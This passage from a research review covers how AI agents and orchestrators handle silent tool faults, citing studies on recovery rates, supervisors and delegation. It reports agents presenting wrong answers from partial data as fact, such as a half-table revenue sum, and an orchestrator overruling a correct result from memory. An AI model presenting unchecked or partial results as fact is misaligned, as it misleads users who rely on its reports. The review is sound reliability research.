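Recovery is also hard to measure because agents vary so much from run to run. Two fault-free runs of the same task left the software in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, only the permanent loss of a tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. Recovery after silent faults was 60.4%, but this measure covers the agent's changes to the software, not what it told the user. A travel-planning agent that only looked up a false price and reported it would still count as having recovered.

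Kraishan also asked two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after each tool call whether the result was what they expected. The share of silent faults they detected barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. The instruction was less specific than ToolMaze's warning, and the faults were subtler, such as a number that was wrong by 20–60% or a list with one item missing. The earlier self-critique experiments found a similar difference between general requests for care and precise instructions about what to check.

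Agents find incomplete data especially hard to notice. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) injected faults into 2,100 runs on real files and databases. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents presented a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of runs. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750. When a tool returned an explicit refusal such as "permission denied", agents mostly admitted that they couldn't get the data. An instruction never to invent values reduced false answers overall but didn't help with partial data, because an agent that adds up the rows it received has no reason to think it is inventing anything.

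### Orchestrators under changing conditions

There are benchmarks for planning under changing conditions, but few scored results for orchestrated systems. *REALM-Bench* (Geng and Chang, 2025) describes eleven planning problems, including campus tours, airport rides, disaster relief and a supply chain. Developers can make them harder by adding parallel activities, dependencies or disruptions. In one, James is flying home for Thanksgiving dinner and learns at 10 a.m. that he will land at 4 p.m. instead of 1 p.m. A good planner would immediately start rearranging the airport pick-ups and the cooking. According to Geng and Chang, current systems start adjusting only at 1 p.m., but the paper gives no scores to support this.

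*REALM-Bench* makes only one comparison, on a ride-sharing example without disruptions. A hand-designed workflow found routes totalling 87 km, while GPT-4o's and DeepSeek R1's routes each totalled 123 km. The models' plans were inefficient, but the example does not test recovery. POrchestra's results on GAIA2, where new messages and requirements arrive during the task, remain better evidence on orchestrated systems.

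Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, compared ways for an orchestrator to respond to tool faults on 100 tasks. One version chose its response to suit the fault, for example by retrying after a timeout, correcting a badly formed request or replacing old data. It succeeded in 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for a version that only retried and 93.8% for one that made a whole new plan. With only one recovery attempt allowed, the success rates were 94.0%, 85.3% and 88.2%, respectively. These results favour a targeted response over a new plan, but the main test used scripted tools, and a live model chose and called the tools only in a small follow-up.

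### What a specialist's summary can hide

An orchestrator might catch wrong data more easily than a specialist because it can compare reports from several sources. But it might also miss faults that a specialist could see, because summaries often leave out the details that reveal them. For example, a hotel specialist may report a room for $300 without mentioning that the search returned only half of its results.

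*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the second possibility. Four models looked up facts such as publication years and economic growth rates, either as single agents or as orchestrators that sent each question to a separate search agent and received only its final answer. When a website refused access, single agents still got about 73% of the affected items right, while the orchestrated systems got 52–54%. The search agent could see that access had been refused, but if it left this out of its answer, the orchestrator had no notice of the fault.

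Some of that gap may have other causes. The affected items differed across systems. Also, each search agent could make only two searches and open only three pages per assignment, whereas a single agent could use more of its shared allowance on a difficult item.

Asking the search agents to report inaccessible pages had mixed results. On questions about recent growth rates, it raised GPT-5's accuracy from 35% to 44% when the orchestrator had to delegate every question, but a single GPT-5 agent scored 89%. The same instruction lowered the accuracy of the smaller gpt-oss-120b from 73% to 64%.

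Orchestrators also introduced silent errors. A user asked when the book *The Night We Met* came out, but GPT-5, as orchestrator, told the search agent to find the release year of a song with that title. The search agent correctly gave the song's year, 2015, but the book dates from 2026. In another run, a search agent gave the right year for a book, but the orchestrator overruled it from memory.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) comes closest to testing how summaries affect the detection of false data. Orchestrators often missed false records when a weaker model read and summarised them, but caught many of the same records when they read them directly. When the summariser was as capable as the orchestrator, detection was almost as good as with direct reading.

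Giving a supervisor the full results also solves only part of the problem. Kaynar and colleagues added a second, stronger model that could see every tool result and used coded checks on the final answer. Correct recovery across all faults rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, but false answers based on partial data fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The supervisor acted only after an error appeared, so it did nothing in 224 of the 324 runs assigned partial data. It mainly checked whether the numbers in the answer came from the tool results, and a sum of half the rows passes that test.

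No published study seems to have put silent faults into a specialist's tools and compared an orchestrator that sees only the summary with one that sees the full results. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studies the related problem of faults in the messages between agents. For a travel planner, an easy precaution would be to look up the price and availability again just before booking, preferably from a second source. This could catch the outdated $240 fare even if neither the specialist nor the orchestrator had noticed anything wrong.
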